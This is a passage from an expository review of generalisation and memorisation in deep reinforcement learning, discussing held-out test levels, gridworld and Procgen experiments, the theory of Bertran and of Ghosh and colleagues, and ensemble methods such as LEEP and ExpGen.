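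### Changing the layout

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) divides states into those the agent visits when it follows its policy, those it could reach by acting differently, and those that cannot arise in its training environment. Sticky actions mostly keep the agent in or near the first group, and random starts move it into the second. Researchers have to change the level itself to reach the third.

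Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, trained a DQN agent on a single gridworld map, which it saw from above, and it learned a route around the obstacles to a goal. When they removed every obstacle, the agent still followed exactly the same route. They concluded that it had memorised the map instead of learning to navigate by sight, and they went on to reconstruct floor plans from the behaviour of trained agents.

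The score alone might not have shown that this agent had memorised its route, so the researchers had to look at its path. Removing obstacles leaves the old route open, so the agent still reaches the goal and loses at most a few steps. Adding an obstacle to the route would be a harder test, because an agent that ignored it would get stuck. The example also comes from one agent on one map. The obstacles never moved during training, so the agent had no reason to take them into account.

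Some robot-control models behave similarly, even though most learn from recorded demonstrations instead of rewards. These models take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that models with over 90% success on a standard set of tasks fell to 0% when the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings changed. The models still made grasping movements when an irrelevant object replaced the target. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), researchers changed the target in both the instruction and the goal but left the scene unchanged, and the models carried out the original task.

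The moved-lava test, in which following a memorised route is dangerous, is one of a set of small environments that Leike, Martic and colleagues built at DeepMind and described in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). The agent has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. It earns a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. It trains on only one layout, and in the test the bridge is one square higher or lower. Leike and colleagues deliberately left such variants out of training, because an agent that had practised on many of them would not need to generalise very far.

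Rainbow and A2C, a close relative of A3C, trained for a million steps. Both learned to collect the reward in training, but in the test they averaged −72.5 and −78.5. Some runs headed straight into the lava. In others, the agent pushed against the same wall until the episode ended after 100 steps, losing 100 points. An agent that replayed its old route would have walked into the lava, so the agents that got stuck at a wall must have reacted to the change, though badly. Their networks were small and dense, so what they learned about lava in one row did not carry over directly to the next.

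An agent could pass the test without having learned to look for lava. Leike and colleagues describe two ways to succeed. The agent can watch where the lava is and steer around it, or it can follow a fixed route that stays as far from the lava as possible in the training layout. The fixed route is a memorised sequence, but if it keeps enough distance, it remains safe when the lava moves by one square. A larger shift, or a different one in each episode, would distinguish these solutions more reliably.

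Failing the test does not prove memorisation either. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds into text and gave them to four models from 2025 without training the models on them. The best possible score in the lava world was about 40. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini averaged around −35, Qwen3-235B-Instruct −55 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking −7. These models had not been trained on one position of the bridge, so they had no training route to repeat. In one failed episode, GPT-5-mini correctly identified the lava but got its own column wrong. It moved up as if it were in line with the gap and hit the lava.

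Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models on the lava world with reinforcement learning. Reward rose steadily, and scores in separate validation runs rose closely with it. This was the clearest success among their four training environments. The comparison with Rainbow and A2C is loose, because the language models had already learned what lava is during pretraining, while the older agents had to learn everything from reward.

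A single altered layout can therefore expose several different weaknesses. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates some of them by changing one part of a gridworld at a time. In one condition, DQN, A2C and PPO agents start from the right side instead of the bottom, while the target and obstacles stay in place. In another, the obstacles begin to move, and in a third, the rewards change. If an agent fails in only one condition, researchers have a better idea of what it depended on. *Latent learning* (2025) makes a similar separation in fixed gridworld mazes, where agents learn to find 15 of a maze's 20 objects. One test sends them to those objects from new starting squares, and another sends them to the five objects they have passed many times but never had as goals.

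### The case for held-out levels

The table lists the main tests. Each alteration is good at exposing one kind of dependence and can miss the others.

| Test | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sticky actions | Fixed lists of moves, such as Brute's | Agents that have memorised a level but can correct a small slip, such as Agent-1 |
| Random starts | Agents that know only the area around their usual route, such as Agent-1 in TUNNEL | Agents that have memorised a level's rewards but can navigate, such as Agent-3 |
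| Removed obstacles | Routes that do not depend on the obstacles, if researchers inspect the path | Dependence on the old map, if researchers look only at whether the agent reaches the goal |
| Moved lava | Routes and reactions that work only in the training layout | Memorised routes that keep a safe distance from the lava |
| Held-out levels | Any loss of performance on new levels from the same generator | The cause of the loss, and false rules that work on every level the generator makes |

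Testing on held-out levels doesn't require researchers to guess what an agent depends on. A new maze changes the walls, the objects and the start together, so a stored route, a soft lookup table and a memorised set of rewards all stop working. Zhang and colleagues recommend separate training and test levels even for environments that are already noisy. With enough training levels, scores on disturbed training levels approach those on held-out levels, but in TUNNEL this took more than 1,000 levels. Researchers need held-out levels to know when they have reached that point.

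*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains agents on one or a few gridworld layouts and tests them on layouts they have never seen. During training, the agents start from random squares, which speeds up learning.

Altered levels are still useful once held-out levels have revealed a gap. Agent-1 and Agent-3 would both do badly on new mazes, Agent-1 because it can't find its way around and Agent-3 because it has learned the wrong rewards, and only the random start distinguishes them. Alterations can also expose a false rule that held-out levels share. If a generator always puts the exit in the right half of the map, an agent that always heads right will do well on every held-out level, and researchers will discover the problem only if they move an exit to the left.

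Many Atari games have no level generator, so Blüml and colleagues propose holding back altered versions of each game as a test set. They warn that agents may eventually overfit to the published alterations too, so the test remains informative only while some alterations are new to the agents.

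## Why maximising reward on a finite set of levels favours memorisation

Training adjusts an agent to earn more reward on its training levels, where memorising can be the best strategy. Suppose an agent starts at a junction between two arms, each three steps long. The goal is at the end of the left arm in half the levels and the right arm in the other half, and the agent can't see it until it gets there. Each level also has its own pattern of background walls, which the agent sees from the start but which is unrelated to the goal's position. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, each step gives a reward of −0.1, and the episode ends after ten steps.

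An agent that ignores the pattern has to search. If it always tries the left arm first, it finds the goal there half the time, after three steps, and earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The other half of the time, it walks three steps in, three back and three into the right arm, and earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so it averages 0.4. An agent that has learned which pattern goes with which arm walks straight to the goal and earns 0.7 every time.

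On new levels, the searching agent still averages 0.4. The other agent has never seen these patterns. If it picks one arm and stays there, it earns 0.7 when it is right and loses 1 over ten steps when it is wrong, for an average of −0.15. In training, however, it averages 0.3 more than the searching agent.

The agent finds this advantage by trial and error, one level at a time. In a level with the goal on the right, an episode earns 0.6 more if the agent happens to try the right arm first rather than the left. Algorithms such as A3C and PPO make an action more likely when it has led to more reward than expected, so turning right becomes more likely for that wall pattern. Levels with the goal on the left produce the opposite update. These updates would cancel out if the network responded identically to all patterns, but a network that can tell the patterns apart can learn which way to turn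 for each. Adding levels makes the patterns harder to learn, but an agent that learns them still earns 0.7 instead of 0.4.

The random-sign mazes also rewarded agents for recognising levels. In the ordinary mazes, a general rule already earned the full 2.1, so memorising earned nothing extra.

### A level as a fixed function

Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of this conflict in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. In their setting, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent's observations may leave out part of the state, such as the position of the goal at the junction. The agent may then need to remember its history, which consists of its observations, actions and rewards so far in the episode.

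They treat a level as a deterministic function that takes a list of actions and returns the resulting states, observations and rewards. In effect, the generator settles every random event in advance. If an enemy turns left or right at random, the level fixes which way it turns after each possible sequence of the agent's moves. The result is a tree like the one Brute searches, with a branch for every action. Four actions and ten steps give 4¹⁰ paths, or about a million, although many of them merge in a grid. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already separated an environment's randomness from its rules in a similar way to analyse the generalisation gap.

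Fixing the random events changes what the agent can predict. An environment has the Markov property if the current state and action are enough to predict what happens next, so that the earlier history adds nothing. With a finite set of levels, the history does add something, because it helps to show which level the agent is in:

P(outcome | history, action) = Σᵢ P(level i | history) × P(outcome | level i, history, action)

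The last term is always 0 or 1, because each level has only one outcome for a given sequence of actions. Suppose the enemy is equally likely to turn left or right under the rules of the game. In a training set of four levels, it happens to turn left in three and right in the fourth, which is the only one with a red background. On these levels, an agent that sees red can be certain that the enemy will turn right, although colour and direction are unrelated in the generator. Bertran and colleagues prove that such coincidences average out over all the training sets the generator could produce, and a very large set comes close to the true rules. In any one small set, an agent can use the coincidences to earn more reward.

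Both the background and the sequence of events can help an agent identify a training level. For instance, only one level might have two enemies before the first platform. Researchers can remove backgrounds, but an agent that needs memory to infer hidden parts of the state can use the same memory to identify the level from past events.

In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) removed nearly all the visual differences between levels of Procgen's Maze game by hiding the walls and the goal. They trained an agent with memory on 128 of these mazes. The agent could discover walls only by trying to move, yet it solved 85% of its training mazes. On new mazes it did about as well as random play, so it was still exploiting what it knew about the training mazes.

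### When a general policy loses in training

An agent with memory condenses its history into a summary, which Bertran and colleagues call a belief. A general belief gives the probability of each possible state under the rules of the generator. A level-specific belief gives the probability of each training level and of each position in that level's tree. Their Lemma 3 compares the two:

best training reward with a level-specific belief ≥ best training reward with a general belief

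best reward on new levels with a general belief ≥ reward on new levels of the policy that was best in training

At the junction, the first line is 0.7 ≥ 0.4 and the second is 0.4 ≥ −0.15. Both lines hold because a level-specific belief keeps everything in the history that helps to predict the training levels, so no other summary of the history can lead to more reward on those levels, and a general belief does the same for the generator as a whole.

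Both lines allow equality. The lemma therefore shows that a general policy can lose in training, not that it always does.

Bertran and colleagues also give an example in which the difference is very large even though the agent sees the whole state. The hidden information is how future random events will turn out. The agent repeatedly pulls one of several levers. If the first of ten levers gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and each of the others does so with probability 0.4, the best general policy always pulls the first lever and earns 0.6 per pull on average. In a single fixed level, however, the agent's earlier pulls determine what each lever will give next. The chance that no lever gives a reward at a given point is 0.4 × 0.6⁹, or 0.4%, so an agent that has memorised the level earns about 0.996 per pull. If the agent picks at random among the levers that give a reward, the same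 list of pulls earns only about 0.43 per pull on a new level.

### How much the bound allows

Lemma 4 limits the generalisation gap by how much the policy reveals about its training levels. It uses mutual information, written MI, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit here is the nat, and an evenly balanced yes-or-no fact is worth 0.69 nats. If the policy's expected total reward always lies between −C/2 and C/2, and there are N training levels, then

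average size of the gap ≤ √( (2C²/N) × MI(training levels, policy) )

The average is over all the training sets that the generator could produce. CoinRun gives a reward of 10 or 0, and subtracting 5 from every total makes these 5 or −5 without affecting the gap, so C is 10. For 500 levels, the bound is therefore √(0.4 × MI).

Since no gap in CoinRun can be larger than 10, the bound is vacuous once the mutual information reaches 250 nats, or half a nat per level. An agent that had memorised the correct arm for 500 junctions would already exceed this limit, with at least 347 nats. Adding levels would not tighten the bound if the agent stored as much about each new one, because the number of levels would cancel out of the formula. The bound tightens only when the total information grows more slowly than the number of levels, as it should when an agent learns a rule that the levels share.

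Researchers cannot measure this mutual information from one trained agent, because it depends on how the policy would have differed after training on other levels. The bound gives a reason to discourage policies that depend closely on their training set, but it doesn't predict the size of a particular generalisation gap.

### The CoinRun experiment

Bertran and colleagues trained agents with memory on 500 CoinRun levels for 256 million frames and compared them with an agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels. Two of the agents in the comparison used standard remedies for overfitting, one with a penalty on large weights and the other with Cutout, which blanks out parts of the image.

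| Agent | Reward on training levels | Reward on new levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.74 | 7.47 | 2.27 |
| Weight penalty | 9.56 | 7.49 | 2.07 |
| Weight penalty and Cutout | 9.36 | 7.99 | 1.37 |
| Ensemble | 9.54 | 8.23 | 1.31 |
| Unlimited levels | 9.14 | 9.05 | 0.09 |

The first and last rows match both lines of Lemma 3. The agent with unlimited levels scored below the baseline on the training levels and well above it on new ones. On training levels where it succeeded, it took an average of 4.65 frames longer than the baseline, in episodes of about 45 to 50 frames. Bertran and colleagues compare the baseline to a speed-runner who knows a level by heart and takes a running jump because the landing is safe. The difference varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 8.39 frames, so the agent with unlimited levels was not slower on every level.

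Their ensemble is meant to make such knowledge less useful during training. It divides the 500 levels into ten groups. One shared network summarises the agent's history, and each group has its own small policy on top. The agent acts on the average of the ten policies, both when it collects experience and when it plays new levels. If one policy has learned to always turn right at a particular junction and the other nine turn right with probability 0.5, the average probability of turning right is (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10 = 0.55. The agent therefore can't reliably follow the memorised route, and it gathers experience of what happens when it goes the other way.

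How the agent collects experience seems to matter. A similar ensemble in which each policy collected its own experience did worse on new levels. However, the full method beat Cutout by only 0.24, with error margins of about 0.2 on each score, and the experiment covers a single game.

### Predicting value also requires recognising the level

Many algorithms, such as A3C and PPO, train a value function alongside the policy, and this also favours identifying levels. The value of a state depends on what lies ahead in that particular level. From the junction, for example, the agent that always searches the left arm first will earn 0.7 in some levels and 0.1 in the others. A value function that ignores the wall pattern can do no better than predict 0.4, which is wrong by 0.3 every time. One that uses the pattern to identify the level can predict perfectly. Training therefore favours a value function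 that identifies levels, even while the policy is still searching.

The policy and value function often share most of their network, so features that identify the level for one are available to the other. In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) examined the shared features of PPO agents trained on 200 levels of each Procgen game. A linear classifier could identify the agent's level from these features 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% by chance. Across games and methods of choosing training levels, the amount of information the features contained about the level had a correlation of 0.6 with the generalisation gap.

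Agents with less information did not always play better. Choosing training levels specifically to reduce this information lowered the classifier's accuracy to 19% and shrank the gap, but these agents also learned less in training and had the worst final scores on new levels.

The DRED paper uses this measure in the same formula as Lemma 4, but identifying the current level is different from having information about the whole training set. Identifying one level out of 200 takes at most ln 200, or 5.3 nats, however much the agent has stored about each. For a game that gives a reward of 10 or 0, the formula would limit the gap to about 2.3. Keshari's heist agents, which also trained on 200 levels, had a gap of 3.94. The measure is a useful indicator of overfitting, but it can't replace the mutual information in Lemma 4.

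In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) gave the policy and the value function of PPO agents separate features. The policy's features then held 20% less information about the level than shared features did, and the value function's held 35% more. This fits the explanation that predicting value requires more knowledge of the level than choosing an action does.

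### When the agent sees everything but doesn't know the rule

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem that arises even when no information is hidden from the agent. In its example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which always shows where the otters are. With enough practice on a few training zoos, the robot can learn to read all their maps correctly, so reading maps earns more reward in training. In a new zoo, the robot may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows.

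Ghosh and colleagues' first experiment turns image classification into a game of repeated guesses. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to guess which of ten categories it belongs to. A correct guess ends the episode. A wrong guess costs 1, and the agent tries again with the same picture, up to 20 times. They trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones. When its first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess until it reached the limit.

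The agent behaved this way because DQN looks for the best action in each state, and the picture does not change after a wrong guess. The researchers had given the agent the result of every possible guess for every training picture, so poor exploration was not the cause. They also tried an agent that guessed at random after its first mistake and one that worked through the categories from most to least likely. All three performed equally well in training, but DQN did worst on new pictures. A policy that has memorised every training picture makes no mistakes in training, so training did not favour policies that can recover from mistakes.

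Suppose an agent gives a new picture a 70% chance of being a shirt, 20% a coat and 10% a dress. The table gives the expected total reward for three strategies.

| Strategy | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 0.3 × (−20) = −6 |
| Guess at random in the best proportions, without memory | about −1.6 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat", then "dress" | 0.2 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.4 |

An agent without memory does best if it guesses each label in proportion to the square root of its probability, here about 52%, 28% and 20%. If it had only one guess, as in ordinary classification, "shirt" would be the best answer. The problem arises only when the agent has several attempts and fails to use them.

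The TUNNEL agent and the agents that got stuck in the moved-lava test also kept repeating an action that wasn't working.

### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues formalise the agent's uncertainty as an epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" refers to a lack of knowledge. Let D be everything the agent could learn from its training levels. Many environments M are consistent with D, and each has a probability P(M | D). In the clothing game, each M is a different way of assigning categories to all possible pictures. An episode then works as follows:

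1. Draw one environment M according to P(M | D).
2. Let the agent act in M, showing it the ordinary state s but not which M it is in.
3. Keep M fixed until the episode ends.

The full state is the pair (M, s), and the agent sees only s. The environment is therefore partially observable even if the original game was not. The policy's expected reward on the test is

J(π) = Σ P(M | D) × (average reward of π in M)

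so the best policy for this POMDP is also the best policy for new levels, provided that the probabilities are right. Each M is a complete environment with all its levels, not a single level. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), which builds on the same idea, stresses that only one of these environments really exists. The others represent what the agent has yet to rule out.

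Under this uncertainty, the best policy may choose an action that is not the best one in any of the possible environments. Suppose there are two equally likely environments and three actions. The first action gives a reward of 1 in environment A and −2 in environment B, the second gives −2 in A and 1 in B, and the third always gives 0. An agent without memory should always choose the third action, because each of the others gives −0.5 on average. An agent with memory could try the first action once and learn from the reward which environment it is in. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy can be optimal in nearly all the possible environments and still do worse than random play on average, if it loses enough reward in the remaining ones.

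Adding randomness to every choice does not always solve the problem. In another of their examples, the goal is at either the far left or the far right of a branching tree. The agent should choose a side at random at the top and then keep going in the same direction. If it makes ten choices, with a 10% chance of error at each one after the first, it reaches the goal in 19% of attempts, compared with 50% if only the first choice is random.

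*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to language models that learn to solve problems by reinforcement learning. In ordinary training, a model can do as well as possible by memorising solutions to its training problems, so nothing encourages it to check or revise an attempt. In an example with four equally likely answers, a fixed policy succeeds a quarter of the time, while one that eliminates wrong answers always succeeds. The proof assumes that the model finds out whether each attempt was right, which is true of a maze with a visible exit but often not of a mathematics problem.

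### LEEP and its results

Nobody can calculate P(M | D) for a game like those in Procgen. Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), which draws four overlapping samples from the training levels and trains a PPO policy on each. LEEP combines the policies by taking the highest probability that any of them gives each action, then rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1. Training also penalises each policy for differing from this combined policy.

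The combined policy varies its actions more where the four policies disagree. If all four give "left" a probability of 0.9, it goes left 90% of the time. If two give "left" 0.9 and the other two give "right" 0.9, the highest values are equal, so it chooses each direction half the time.

With 200 training levels, LEEP did better than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about as well on BigFish. These four games were chosen because earlier agents had done much worse on new levels than on training levels. With only 50 levels of Maze, PPO's performance on new levels fell during training until it was worse than the untrained policy's, while LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without the penalty and a version that averaged the four policies instead of taking the highest values both did better than PPO but worse than LEEP.

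LEEP did less well when Zisselman and colleagues ran it on all 16 Procgen games for 25 million steps, beating PPO on new levels in only three.

| Game | PPO, training / new levels | LEEP, training / new levels |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 9.1 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 6.6 |
| Heist | 6.1 / 2.4 | 7.1 / 4.5 |
| BigFish | 8.9 / 2.9 | 8.9 / 4.9 |
| Dodgeball | 6.4 / 2.2 | 3.3 / 1.9 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 / 24.9 | 5.3 / 3.2 |

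In StarPilot, LEEP had barely learned to play its training levels, so the result shows slow learning more than poor generalisation. LEEP splits its training experience among four policies, whereas PPO uses the same amount to train one.

Zisselman and colleagues kept the idea of acting on uncertainty but replaced LEEP's random moves with deliberate exploration. Their method, ExpGen, trains one policy to visit as many different states as possible and ten others to earn reward. If enough of the ten agree on an action, the agent takes it; otherwise it explores for a few steps. ExpGen scored 8.3 on new Maze levels and 7.4 on new Heist levels, well above LEEP in both. After training on 200 Maze levels, the exploring policy had a gap of 1.7%, compared with 38.8% for a policy trained to reach the goal. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that exploring is harder to memorise because it doesn't depend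 on where the reward is.

These results support the claim that agents need a way to recover from wrong guesses, at least in mazes. They are weaker evidence for the theory as a whole, because ensembles can improve generalisation for other reasons. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025) trained several new networks to copy a finished agent and averaged their outputs. With varied enough data, the average generalised significantly better than the original agent. The paper's explanation is that averaging helps networks respond in the same way to equivalent situations, such as a scene and its rotated copy. This explanation doesn't involve hidden environments or recovery from mistakes.

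Exploration also carries a risk that Procgen mostly hides. Zisselman and colleagues warn that in some settings a single wrong action can lead to disaster. For example, an agent at the edge of a lava lake can't safely try each action until one works.

### Two accounts of the same failure

The junction shows how the two theories differ. We can add a third agent, which follows the wall pattern first but turns back if it finds no goal. We can also add a second generator, in which the pattern does indicate the correct arm, but the agents have learned to read it imperfectly and are right in only 80% of new levels.

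| Agent | Training levels | New levels, meaningless pattern | New levels, pattern read correctly 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the pattern and commits | 0.7 | −0.15 | 0.36 |
| Ignores the pattern and searches | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Follows the pattern but turns back if wrong | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.58 |

Bertran and colleagues explain the difference between the first two rows of the training column. If the pattern is meaningless, the goal's position is hidden, and only an agent that recognises the level can know it. Training then favours memorisation over the general policy. This argument applies only when information is hidden from the agent, whether about the present state or about future random events.

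Ghosh and colleagues explain why training does not distinguish the first row from the third. Under the second generator, the pattern shows where the goal is, but the agents have seen too few examples to read it reliably. The first choice is always correct in training, so an agent that cannot turn back loses no reward until it meets a new level.

The two accounts also lead to different advice. Bertran and colleagues want the policy to ignore whatever identifies the level. For Ghosh and colleagues, the best policy acts on its uncertain knowledge and then learns from what happens. In the right-hand column, the second approach does better when the clue has some value. If the pattern is meaningless, ignoring it and checking it do equally well.

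### Do the arguments need discrete states?

Both theories apply to continuous states. With a fixed seed, a simulated robot also produces a fixed sequence of states and rewards for any given list of actions, so it fits Bertran and colleagues' definition of a level. Their bound depends on the number of levels, the range of rewards and the mutual information, but not on the number of states. Ghosh and colleagues don't limit the number of states either. In the junction example, an agent controlling a sliding puck with real-valued position and speed would have the same incentive.

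The algorithms depend more on discrete actions. LEEP compares the probabilities of Procgen's 15 possible actions one by one, and ExpGen relies on several networks choosing the same action. Two networks that control a robot arm will almost never choose exactly the same torque, so these methods would need another measure of agreement. Averaging is easier to transfer to continuous actions. Weltevrede and colleagues illustrate their theory with a robot arm whose shoulder is at one of four angles around the goal in training and at any angle in the test.

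How much of the level the agent can observe matters more than whether the state space is continuous. In Cartpole, the agent can see everything that the seed sets, so identifying the seed would give it no further information, and a policy that balances the pole from every start loses no reward in training. The agent may still be unsure what to do from unfamiliar starting positions, the kind of uncertainty Ghosh and colleagues describe. But if the seed also set something the agent couldn't see, such as the mass of the pole, recognising a training seed could again earn extra reward.

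## How the number and variety of training layouts affects memorisation

With more levels, an agent has more solutions to store and meets each level less often, but it can still practise a general rule in every episode.

The number of training mazes affects whether memorising their solutions takes less training than learning a general rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent needs 200 attempts to memorise the solution to one maze, and 100,000 attempts spread over many mazes to learn a rule that solves them all. Memorising and learning the rule would then take the same number of attempts if there were 500 mazes. With 50 mazes, the agent can memorise every solution in 10,000 attempts. Its training reward is then close to the maximum, so further training does little to push it towards the rule. With 5,000 mazes, memorising every solution would take a million attempts, ten times as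 many as learning the rule.

A larger set is also more likely to include counterexamples to false rules. If half of a generator's mazes have the exit on the right, the chance that every maze in a set does is one in 32 for five mazes and one in 1,024 for ten.

In practice the change from memorising to learning a rule is gradual, because a network can store some solutions while it learns part of a rule. The number of levels at which the rule becomes easier to learn than separate solutions also depends on the game, the network and the training method, so a number that is enough in one experiment may be far too small in another.

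### From one level to 128,000

Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, first trained A2C agents on single levels of a simple version of Zelda, in which the player has to grab a key and leave through a door while avoiding enemies. The game has five human-designed levels. An agent trained only on the first level scored 6.97 there, out of a possible 8, but between −0.58 and 0.07 on the other four, where random play scored between −0.11 and 0.18. The researchers also trained an agent on the fifth level alone, and tested both agents on two sets of generated levels. The agents did worse than random play in seven of the twelve tests on unfamiliar levels.

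An agent that scores below random play must have learned something that does harm in the new level. The TUNNEL agent, for example, kept walking into a wall, while a random player at least keeps moving. Justesen and colleagues conclude that such agents memorise sequences of actions, though the scores would look much the same if the agents had memorised the level instead. Agents trained on the first four levels did better on the fifth, scoring 1.91 out of 8, but this was still far below the 7 to 8 points they earned on each training level.

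At the other end of the range, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reports results for up to 409,600 levels. In CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to a coin at the far right. In RandomMazes, the agent moves through square mazes 3 to 25 squares wide and sees only the 9 × 9 squares around it. The table gives the percentage of levels solved in training, then the percentage of new levels solved, after 256 million steps. The two CoinRun columns show results for a network with three convolutional layers and for the deeper Impala network. The maze agents used the Impala network with a memory added.

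| Training levels | CoinRun, three-layer network | CoinRun, Impala | RandomMazes, Impala with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 97.7 / 84.8 | 92.1 / 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 | 92.9 / 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 99.2 / 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 / 97.7 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1 / 99.1 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 | 98.8 / 99.4 |

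With Impala, 4,000 levels were nearly enough to close the gap between training and test performance in CoinRun. In RandomMazes, the gap was still almost 12 points at 16,000 mazes and closed only at about 128,000. In the 2018 maze study, the agent needed far fewer levels in empty rooms, where it saw everything at once. In RandomMazes the agent needs a memory, which can also help it recognise its training mazes. This is probably one reason it needs so many mazes, although the researchers also wonder whether this kind of memory suits the task.

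A better network doesn't help much if there are too few training levels. When trained on only 100 CoinRun levels, both networks solved about 67% of new ones. With 500 training levels, Impala solved 80% and the other network solved 71%. Impala's lead grew to more than 17 percentage points with 4,000.

The same experiments show how quickly practice on each level declines as the number of levels grows. The CoinRun agent with unlimited levels met about two million of them in 256 million steps. Over a similar number of episodes, an agent with only 100 levels attempts each one about 20,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels attempts each one about 125 times. If every episode brings a new level, memorising a level's solution never increases the agent's reward.

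Training scores in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game where the agent has to find several coins scattered over a large level, show the change from storing solutions to learning rules. Agents with 100 levels averaged 14.0 in training and 2.2 on new levels. With 1,600 levels, the training score fell to 10.4 while the score on new levels rose to 8.9. With unlimited levels, both scores were about 16. Agents with an intermediate number of levels had too many to memorise well but had not yet learned general skills that worked as well as memorisation. The researchers attribute the later rise in training scores to the mix of easy and hard levels in a large set, which helps agents learn skills that carry over between levels.

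The training method matters too. In the gridworld mazes of *Latent learning*, the agent has to find objects it has often passed but never had as goals. The main reinforcement learning experiment used 3,072 mazes. When the researchers cut the number to 100, performance on the test objects dropped sharply, even for an agent with access to records of relevant earlier episodes. Yet such records did help a second type of agent that trained on only 100 mazes and learned by copying the best routes. This agent also saw the maze as text instead of pixels, and its mazes were smaller, so the researchers could not tell which difference was responsible.

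This test suggests another benefit of large training sets, though it does not measure the usual generalisation gap because the mazes are familiar. During training, the agent looked for five objects in turn in the same maze. An agent trained on a large set often finds itself in a maze it barely knows, so it can get more reward by using what it has seen since the episode began, whereas an agent trained on 100 mazes can rely more on what its weights already store.

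The agent's experience was also less varied than the count of 3,072 mazes suggests. The researchers sampled the k-th most common maze with probability proportional to 1/k, so the 100 most common mazes account for about 60% of all episodes.

### Learning from a few small layouts

Some agents need far fewer training layouts because their design makes a general solution easier to find. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* compares several agents on 12 × 12 grids, where each square contains lava with probability 0.4 and at least one safe path leads to the goal. The agents trained on 1, 5, 25, 50 or 100 layouts, or on a new layout in every episode.

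A DQN variant without planning did well on its 50 training layouts but badly on new ones. It matched the thesis's own planning agent, Skipper, only when every episode used a new layout. Skipper generates 32 possible intermediate positions, keeps 12 of them, estimates the distances between them and plans a route. The part of Skipper that carries out the moves receives only a few small patches of the grid. When the researchers instead gave this part the whole grid through a dense network, Skipper did significantly worse on new layouts.

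Director, another planning agent, got worse as the number of training layouts grew, so planning alone does not explain the result. Skipper learned poorly from a single layout, probably because its position generator has to learn what stays fixed within a layout and what changes, and one layout gives it nothing to compare. The test layouts had more or less lava than the training ones, so these scores measure adaptation to a change in difficulty as well as to new layouts.

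Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, had the more ambitious goal of learning policies that solve every instance of a problem, whatever its size. Their ten types of problem come from classical planning, a branch of AI in which a program receives an exact description of the objects, the possible actions and the goal. In one, a robot with two grippers carries balls from one room to another. The agents trained with at most nine balls and were tested with 12 to 50. In another, the agent must visit squares of a grid. The training grids had at most nine squares, and the test grids had up to 100.

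The agents used an actor-critic method from the same family as A2C. The version that considered every possible next state during training solved all 147 test instances across six of the ten problem types, and 46 of 73 across the other four. A memorised solution for nine balls would not work for 50, so these agents must have learned something general.

Much of their success probably comes from how they represent the problem. A state is a list of facts, such as which blocks have nothing on top of them, and the goal is a list of facts of the same kind. A graph network applies the same small functions to every fact of a given type and passes the results between the objects involved. Its output does not depend on the objects' names, and it works for any number of objects. In these tests, the agent could not revisit a state, which prevented it from going round in circles. It also knew which states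 could follow the current one and only had to choose among them, whereas the agents in the 2018 mazes had to learn even the effect of walls from experience.

The failures of Ståhlberg and colleagues' agents show that the representation matters, but the researchers did not train the same agents on pictures, so their results cannot show how much of the improvement comes from it. In Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages, the agents solved 36% of the test instances because the graph network could not determine whether a vehicle carrying a package was already in the right city. When the researchers added this fact to the state, the agents solved 91%. No compact general policy can find the shortest route in every instance, so the researchers also stopped rewarding the shortest route and instead rewarded reaching the goal without going in circles. With both changes, the agents solved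 100%.

In another problem, the agent must collect rewards scattered over a grid. The network passes information along only 30 times, so it cannot measure distances of more than 30 steps, and the agent fails to head for rewards further away. More training levels would not remove this limit.

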